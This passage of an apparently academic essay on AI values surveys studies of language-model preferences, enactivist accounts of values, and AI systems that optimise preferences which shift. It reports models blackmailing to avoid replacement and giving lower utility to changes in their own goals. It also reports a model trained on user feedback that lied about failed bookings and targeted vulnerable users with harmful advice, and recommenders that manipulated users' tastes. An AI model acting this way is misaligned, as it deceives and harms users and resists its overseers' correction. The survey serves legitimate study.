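This might happen more easily in language models than in Turner's robot with the rubbish bin. The robot has a single task, and computations about rubbish are enough to do it. A language model trains on a huge variety of tasks, and one of the few things they share is that something scores the result. Computations about what the scorer rewards can help with all of them, so training keeps strengthening those computations. Language models also learn from text about how developers train and grade them. Turner was right that reward need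 not become the goal, but it seems more likely to with this kind of training.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Training may give a model goals that nobody specified. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such goals by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each one.

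They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has one of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

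This function fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip. Larger models' rankings of lotteries also matched expected utility more closely. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

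The models had some preferences that no developer would have wanted. Mazeika and colleagues found the numbers of lives in different countries between which a model was indifferent, and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in AI models.

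### How stable are these preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held when the wording was changed or translated. Other researchers found less consistency. *From Stability to Inconsistency (2025)* reports that asking models about moral dilemmas in several ways reveals contradictions in their answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently? (2025)* found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

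*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead of the wording. Five models chose between outcomes either with no particular context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in any of six of the seven world regions, but it did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when given no particular context.

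A ghostwriter would also make different choices for a tabloid and for a school essay without changing her values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the models' preferences shifted or only the models' guesses about what the user expected. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one context is a poor guide to what a model will do in another.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers one version to some other outcome, it should also prefer any better version to that outcome. On average, the models' choices followed this pattern without any reversals in only 59.5% of cases. The best result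 was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

The test is strict, because a small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. But when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better. They also tended to make the same choice almost every time, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the reversals. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Letting a model reason first usually helped, and it raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25% to 58%.

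A model may instead have several consistent rankings and switch between them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain something like a parliament because they learn from millions of authors who disagree, and that its votes can form cycles like this one. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking.

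It is doubtful whether these are rankings of value, though. It also took several rankings to account for some models' answers about which of two American cities has more people, a question on which authors don't have competing values. OLMo 3 7B's answers required the equivalent of nearly five rankings for cities and between two and three for the car. At least some of the structure probably comes from patchy knowledge or different rules of thumb.

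### Do the preferences guide what models do?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because choosing between descriptions alone has no consequences for a model. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. All else equal, they would choose a question from the reference category over one of these about 86% of the time. These preferences were similar across models from ten companies, and more capable models had stronger and less circular preferences.

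That agrees with Mazeika and colleagues about the effect of capability. It seems to contradict Ajayi and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. A model can rank a fixed list without circular preferences and still respond erratically when someone slightly improves one item.

Wang and colleagues point out that some of these preferences are probably not an intended result of training, which often rewards models for doing tedious work. In that respect, these preferences resemble the values in shard theory, which form under a reward without copying it. But they are dispositions to choose one task over another, and such a disposition isn't necessarily a value, as when a person prefers crosswords to filing.

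A stronger test is whether a model will work for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of their further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome a model had been offered preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to make an effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of writing better texts.

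The models wrote worse texts when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor, so the promise had some effect on them, even though they may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models (2026)*, from October, still treats it as an open question whether measured preferences are stable characteristics of a model.

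People defend their values as well as act on them. Mazeika and colleagues looked for something similar by including futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models gave these futures lower utilities, especially when the reversed preference had been strong. One would expect this of an agent that protects its goals, but the models were again only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that any of them resisted a real change.

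## Do values require a body that maintains itself?

A language model keeps running the same way whatever it chooses in such experiments. Enactivists think that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. They consider this point about language models decisive, because in their view nothing can matter to a system that has nothing to lose. They also think that moving the reward signal inside the agent wouldn't be enough, because the standard of success has to come from what the agent is.

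### From staying alive to having needs

The argument begins with autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self" and "making"), a word the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for what they took to be the defining property of living things. A cell makes itself by turning food into the proteins and fats that form its membrane and the molecular machinery that processes more food. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars using machines built in other factories.

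A cell's existence is also precarious. A stone lasts as long as nothing happens to it, but a cell's proteins wear out and its membrane leaks, so it falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Some events therefore help it continue and others hinder it, so sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat can fail too, but only by a standard set by somebody who wanted the room at 20 degrees, whereas the cell's standard follows from its own organisation.

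Self-maintenance isn't quite enough to give a system values, because a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard to separate flames from living things. A flame that is running out of wax can't do anything differently, but a bacterium that senses less sugar tumbles and swims off in a new direction, even though nobody has given it a score. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who developed the argument after Varela, made this ability to regulate oneself a condition for anything to matter to a living system.

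Enactivists disagree about whether a machine could meet these conditions. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes positions ranging from a strict one that requires a living metabolism to softer ones that accept other kinds of self-maintenance. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) is stricter still, arguing that no computation could have standards of its own because a physical process counts as a computation only under an observer's interpretation. But a computer running a program is also a physical object, and even if the argument is right about computations, it doesn't rule out such an object maintaining itself.

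### Two verdicts on today's AI

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) combines autopoiesis with natural selection. He thinks evolution has given organisms "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Selectors that evolved later work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain walks around the bush. In people, the selectors also include beliefs and social norms.

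A language model has no such history and no process of its own to maintain. It produces text for people, and it would stop if its electricity failed. It has learned to imitate human value judgements from human text and feedback, so Heylighen concludes that it has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He doesn't think a robot body would change this, because a robot is made of hard, inert parts and needs little besides a charged battery.

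Heylighen's further conclusion that language models have no motive to preserve themselves or seek power doesn't follow. Omohundro's argument applies to any agent that needs to keep existing to finish its task, and a model can also learn self-preservation from the people whose writing it imitates. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) cite a simulation in which language models sometimes attacked competitors for scarce resources instead of doing their assigned tasks, and tests by Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

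Heylighen also claims that no utility function could capture what an organism values, partly because there are too many possible futures to evaluate. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. But the utility function for chess is very simple, since only winning, drawing and losing count. The number of sequences makes it hard to find the best move, but doesn't make the utility function harder to write. His better argument is that people rely on many values they aren't aware of, so they can't write them all down.

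The other verdict comes partly from Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A program that learns to label photographs fails both tests, because it can't tell whether a label is right until someone supplies the answer. A thermostat can at least register how far the room is from the target temperature. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by its results, including delayed ones, but its standard still comes from outside, through the reward function.

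Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic motivation has reduced this dependence but not removed it. A designer who rewards a robot for getting better at predicting its surroundings doesn't have to choose what it learns, but has still chosen learning as the goal. This is consistent with the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether reward can express every goal, not who sets the goal.

### Reward under another name

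The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference looks like a promising way to formalise the enactive view. It starts from systems that maintain themselves over time, and it is meant to do without reward. Its agents have a prior, a probability distribution over the states or observations they "expect", and they act to make those expectations come true. For example, an animal whose prior gives a high probability to being warm and fed would look for food because being hungry is improbable under that prior.

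When an agent can observe its situation fully, it picks the plan with the lowest value of

*G* = Σ *Q*(*s*) log [*Q*(*s*) / *C*(*s*)],

where *Q*(*s*) is the probability of ending up in state *s* under the plan, and *C*(*s*) is the probability of *s* under the prior. *G*, the expected free energy, measures how far the predicted future is from the preferred one. It has two parts:

*G* = −Σ *Q*(*s*) log *C*(*s*) − *H*(*Q*).

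The first part is the goal-seeking one. *H*(*Q*) is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the plan spreads its probability over different states.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show what happens if the prior is proportional to the exponential of a reward, *C*(*s*) = exp(β*R*(*s*)) / *Z*. The number β sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm undoes the exponential, which leaves

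*G* = −β × (expected reward) − *H*(*Q*) + log *Z*.

Since log *Z* is the same for every plan, the agent maximises β times the expected reward, plus entropy. The conversion also works in reverse, because the logarithm of any prior that rules nothing out can serve as a reward.

The entropy makes a real difference, though. Suppose an animal's prior gives being fed 80% and being hungry 20%. With β at 1, this is equivalent to a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, for being fed and 0 for being hungry. It can have a certain meal or an 80% chance of one:

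| | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain meal | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 80% chance of a meal | 1.11 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

A reward maximiser takes the certain meal, but the active inference agent takes the gamble because it matches the agent's prior exactly. The agent prefers being fed to being hungry, but prefers a gamble between the two to being fed for certain. This violates independence, so no utility function over being fed and being hungry can represent its preferences. If β is 2, the prior for being fed rises to about 94% and the certain meal scores higher than the gamble, 2.77 to 2.72. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the best plan by this measure always maximises expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties between such plans.

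Active inference also builds exploration into *G*, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds it as a separate bonus. If the agent can't observe its situation fully, *G* has a further term that favours plans leading to clear observations. If the agent is still learning how the world works, another term favours plans that would teach it something.

None of these differences explains where the prior comes from. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that a designer generally has to specify the prior in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function. In their experiment, agents had to cross a grid of nine squares. Agents with a precise target for every step succeeded every time from the eighth attempt onwards, while those with only a final goal took longer to learn and kept making mistakes, though they learned more about the grid.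 *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise compares part of active inference models to an ad hoc reward function.

The paper *Active inference* (2019) notes that agents can also learn their priors. But an agent that learned only from how often things happen would come to prefer whatever was usual, including hunger if it was usually hungry. A defender could reply that a living animal's body supplies the prior. In that case, the body makes the standard the animal's own, and the mathematics only describes it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) observes that the same mathematics may also fit pendulums, power grids and candles, which have no standards.

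### Does the standard really come from within?

Enactivists have a good answer to the objection that natural selection is an outside source too. Evolution explains how a bacterium got its sensors, but the bacterium's need for sugar depends only on how it works now. If lightning struck a pond and happened to produce an exact copy of a bacterium, the copy would have no ancestors but would still starve without food.

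Heylighen can't use this answer as easily, because he thinks selection gave living things their drive. Selection and self-maintenance can also conflict. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies has succeeded by the standard of natural selection, even though it has failed to keep itself alive. Heylighen avoids the conflict by counting reproduction as part of autopoiesis, but then the standard is no longer whether an individual body maintains itself.

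Human values are even less tied to survival. Honesty often puts people at a disadvantage, and people have starved themselves to death for a political cause. Some enactivists reply that habits and ways of life maintain themselves too, because they last only as long as someone keeps practising them. A hunger striker may therefore be preserving her life as an activist while sacrificing her body. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for requiring a metabolism, since a pattern of behaviour in a machine might also sustain itself. It also doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones, because an addiction can sustain itself as well as honesty can.

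Heylighen traces people's sense of fairness partly to old biological instincts. A child also learns fairness and honesty from her parents, stories, and praise and blame, and may later defend both against the people who taught her. So a preference learned from others can become a value. Self-maintenance may explain why anything matters to a creature at all, but it explains much less about why a person values justice. A bacterium has needs, yet it can't defend anything as worth caring about.

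A reward function can describe the needs themselves. For example, a programmer can use a homeostatic reward to give a simulated rat a set-point for its body temperature. Enactivists reply that writing down a need doesn't create one. If the programmer enters 73°C instead of 37°C, the simulated rat will seek out 73°C and do well there, because heat can't damage it. A real rat would die at that temperature, regardless of the set-point anyone wrote down. This difference is a good reason to deny that the simulated rat needs warmth, but it doesn't show that a reward function with the right numbers leaves out anything the real rat needs.

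### Machines with something to lose

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It might mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in practice. Masumori and colleagues made it a matter of money in an experiment where six agents, which ran on several companies' language models, acted on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to the language model used some of the budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

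The agents wrote essays, composed music and looked for ways to earn a living. None earned enough to survive with a starting balance of $600, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. Around the twelfth week, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5.

The researchers removed the software's default instructions that the agents had no goals of their own and should not pursue self-preservation, and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then acted on their own initiative far more often, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged from what the new wording suggested. They don't claim that the agents are autopoietic. An enactivist would add that the researchers stepped in when the agents couldn't support themselves, and that death in this experiment was only a rule, whereas changing a rule can't keep a bacterium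 from starving.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes giving simulated agents a limited supply of energy. An agent rewarded for keeping many options open may settle in a small area where it can easily switch between many states, and scarcity would force it to move on. The experiment would test whether scarcity produces richer behaviour, but the researcher would still have chosen the reward.

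A more telling test would use a robot that has no reward function and has to repair and replace its own parts, including the ones that control it. If it came to avoid dangers that nobody had listed, such as salty air that corrodes its joints, that would support the enactivists. A second robot could have technicians to repair it and a reward for staying in working order. If it coped with new dangers as well as the first, self-maintenance would have added nothing to what a robot can do. Enactivists could still argue that only the first robot had anything at stake, but they couldn't use its behaviour as evidence.

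The most direct test of Heylighen's account would be programs that copy themselves with small variations and compete for electricity. He thinks selection could give such programs values of their own that conflict with people's, and he advises against letting AI agents replicate.

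## What happens when an AI optimises fixed preferences for people who change?

Developers train most AI systems to serve people's preferences, which can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her new request or her earlier one.

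The AI may also have caused Alice's change of mind. If developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She then ends up satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### A model of a person who changes

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

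- a set of states *s* of the outside world
- a set of cognitive states θ of the person, which cover anything that affects how she evaluates events
- a set of actions *a* that the AI can take
- a rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function for each cognitive state, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′ | θ).

An AI's actions can change a person's reward function as well as the world. The term "cognitive state" here covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning a person's reward function can't reliably separate them.

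In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob rates the two actions as follows:

| | Conspiracy content | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Each row applies to Bob's whole future. The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. Bob's DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under both rows.

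Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world does not remove the ambiguity. It lets a single reward function cover both rows, just as a single function of age covered the woman who loved concerts at 20 and quiet evenings at 60, but someone still has to decide what number to enter for the first conspiracy video. Bob rates it −100 before he watches it, and the Bob he is about to become rates it 100. Entering −100 may seem natural, but it is a decision to let people judge each moment by the preferences they have at that moment.

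In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100, including those she gets when she is tired. Her payoffs are exactly the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on payoffs has to treat the two cases alike. But many people would side with the original Bob and the energised Diana.

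### When it pays to change Bob

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy content every time costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, for a total of

−100 + 100(*H* − 1).

| Steps | Always conspiracy content | Always nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
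| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Adding up these numbers assumes that the original Bob and the converted Bob use the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for Aneri's present and future selves. A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right, but that conclusion depends on the shared scale. If we multiply the original Bob's ratings by ten, doing nothing earns 100*H* and converting him earns −1,000 + 100(*H* − 1). The second total is always lower, so the AI would leave him alone. Asking Bob for better numbers may not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in the other direction, and so on without end.

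They define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every optimal policy π*,

*P*(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ *P*(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing).

Any AI that does as well as possible by that objective will alter how the person's reward function develops, even if only as an unintended side effect.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that long horizons create influence incentives in a whole class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. She gets the second only if the AI takes a particular action, and then she keeps it forever. There are finitely many states, and chance plays no part. Let *r̄*(before) be the highest average real-time reward per step that the AI can earn over an endless future without changing her. Let *r̄*(after) be the average that some policy earns once it has changed her. If

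*r̄*(after) − *r̄*(before) > ε

for some positive ε, then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

This is because changing her loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain continues at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 1 more per step, the AI comes out ahead after a little over 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can recover, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem's condition doesn't require that the change be good for the person or that she would have agreed to it.

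### Why short horizons don't help enough

An AI that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves the original Bob alone. It also can't learn to influence people in ways that take longer than its planning horizon. Short horizons therefore look like a simple precaution, and some researchers have recommended them.

Planning further ahead can reduce clickbait without eliminating it. Suppose a user's reward is 5 for an honest headline and 8 for clickbait, but one piece of clickbait leaves her so disillusioned that she gets only 1 from whatever comes next. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead starts with an honest headline, because following it with clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait earns only 8 + 1 = 9. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But the two-step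 recommender still serves clickbait at the last step, because the plan includes no later rewards that the user's disillusionment could reduce.

In one constructed example, influencing people is the best plan for planning horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A system that can influence people in many ways may therefore have no safe horizon, because a horizon that removes the incentive for one kind of influence can create an incentive for another.

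### Derek the poet

Real-time reward gives the AI credit for making people easier to please. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences would remove this credit. Developers do something similar when they learn a model of what someone wants and then train an AI on it for a long time.

In an example from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate it if he became one. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By his initial preferences, a life of poetry is a success, so an AI that optimises those preferences gets him to write and keeps encouraging him for as long as it can. By the preferences he has as a poet, each time step scores −10, for a total of −1,000 after a hundred steps. The AI would do the same however low that score was.

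The AI has changed Derek's preferences as a side effect of giving him what he used to want, although its objective didn't reward this. Derek never expected poetry to make him happy and wanted it anyway, which could be a defence of the AI, but that defence gets weaker each year he wants to stop.

An AI that optimises for people's initial preferences can also trap them in those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he recovers, convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not free him, because while he is a conspiracy theorist he will say he likes things as they are.

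### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when people change. The methods in the third column resemble these objectives only under simplifying assumptions.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Similar existing method | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time | Converts Bob |
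| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Training chatbots on ratings that people give after seeing the answer | Converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Learning a reward model once, then training on it | Makes Derek miserable and can lock people in |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the AI | Recommender systems with a penalty for changing users | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't aim for better preferences than she would have had anyway |
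| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | None | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | Recommender systems that maximise the next click | Serves clickbait, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody considers correct | Correcting for people's biases, or asking what they would want if they knew more | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it, as with Derek |
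| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | None | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Final reward evaluates the AI's actions by the person's preferences at the end. This is appealing because people often understand a decision better afterwards, but it also lets the AI influence the preferences used to evaluate it. The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because he will then rate it by his new preferences, much as the adoptive father in Pettigrew's example approved of the nudge that had given him his new values. With Derek, the best plan by final reward is to push him to write poetry until the last step and then stop, so that he becomes ambitious again and is glad about the poems.

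ParetoUD, one of two objectives that the researchers propose themselves, requires the AI to be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every reward function the person could come to have must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one where no change would score higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. This allows some influence. A piano teacher would pass if the pupil approved of the lessons both before and after learning to play. But the original Bob vetoes all conspiracy content, and the tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but it may leave Diana on the couch for good.

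A designer therefore has to either accept an AI that is often useless or decide which changes in a person are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI alignment should mean governing how preferences develop instead of satisfying them as they are.

Each failure in the eight comparisons occurs in a small case that the researchers built, with payoffs they chose. One such case is enough to show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often this happens in real products. The comparisons also don't prove that every possible objective fails. Some of the failures are matters of moral judgement, as in Derek's case, and others may have a simpler remedy. If Bob has merely come to believe something false, one could score the AI's actions by what he would think if his beliefs were correct. That wouldn't help Derek, who need not be wrong about any fact.

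A DR-MDP also can't represent higher-order preferences, so Bob can rate conspiracy content but can't express an objection to being changed. The formalism also assumes that we can tell what would happen if the AI did nothing. This is hard to apply to a social media feed, which has to show something.

### Simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a recommender system with simulated users to test whether learning algorithms act on such incentives. Each user's taste was a direction, like a compass bearing, and users found content more engaging if it pointed in a similar direction. Users drifted towards tastes that they expected the system to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to serve.

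The researchers compared a short-sighted system, which maximised immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one. They scored what users consumed against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A third system was also far-sighted, but its training objective gave all three scores equal weight.

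| Average score by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. It did this by moving users to a part of the circle where they were easy to please. Judged by users' initial tastes, the content they ended up with had slightly negative value. The third system largely avoided this but got 30% less engagement than the ordinary far-sighted system. A company that measures success by engagement would have little reason to use the third system.

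Companies can't see their users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer tastes from past choices and predict how a new system would change them. A system trained only on these predictions did almost as well on the three scores combined (15.52 compared with 16.05). This suggests a company could estimate such effects before releasing a system. However, they designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's tastes. It shows that an algorithm can find such an incentive when there is one, but not that any real recommender has done so.

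Unlike a recommender, which has to choose from existing content, a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. The simulation assumed that users who tried the harmful activity would enjoy it and then give better ratings.

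Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also tried a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

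Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

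Most of this is flattery and deception rather than a change in what people want; the drug users, for example, already wanted drugs. The undecided smokers are closest to Bob's case, since the model got them to do something that would improve its later ratings. All of this happened within one or two turns, which is further evidence that short horizons are not a reliable safeguard. Language models simulated the users, so the results show what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often real users would give it.

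### Measurements on real people

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, at least on matters of fact. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, the opposite of what happened to Bob. The effect lasted at least two months. In another study the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time if it knew some basic facts about the person it was talking to.

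A person can drop a conspiracy theory without changing her values, so *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which tested moral judgements, is more relevant here. Short conversations with a chatbot shifted these judgements in the intended direction, and the shifts were still there 14 days later. The wavering that Keswani and colleagues measured can't explain this, because it wouldn't consistently move people in the direction the chatbot was arguing for. The paper suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than persuasion by people, perhaps because a chatbot can fit its arguments to each listener, though that explanation is still a guess.

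A judgement on one moral question is also narrower than a person's general priorities. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) looked for changes in those priorities. In three rounds, 200 adults read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed answer the researchers put together from the same three models. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the conversation rather than from reading AI advice. Those who had the conversation shifted towards values that concern oneself more than other people, but only temporarily.

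Nobody had asked these chatbots to change anyone's values, so in one respect the result is more worrying than deliberate persuasion. But the shift was temporary, which fits the earlier evidence that adults' abstract values are quite stable. The conversation may only have drawn people's attention to certain considerations for a while. Neither experiment measured the effect of talking to an assistant every day for years.

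### Lock-in across a society

An influence too small to matter for one person could still matter if hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI models learn from people's writing and people then learn from the models. When an AI repeats users' own opinions back to them, they can mistake this for independent support.

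The paper presents a mathematical model of a community whose members update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In this model, the community inevitably settles on a false belief if there is such a feedback loop and people trust one another at least moderately. Simulations with language models in place of people converged in the same way. The researchers also analysed WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After the release of new GPT versions, the range of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower.

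That drop is what the hypothesis predicts, but it could have other causes. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it different tasks. Writing about fewer things also doesn't show that people have come to believe anything false, let alone that their values have changed.

Tomašev and colleagues model values directly. Each simulated person has values *V*, and a personal AI has an estimate *M* of them. *E* stands for the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions, and it keeps moving. Leaving aside random variation and the influence of friends, the values and the estimate change at each moment by

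change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here α is how strongly the AI pulls the person towards its estimate of her values, *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how quickly the AI updates its estimate. The estimate is an average of her past values, so the AI pulls her back towards them.

If conditions move at a steady speed, her values eventually trail behind them by a constant

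(α + λ) / (λ*w*) steps.

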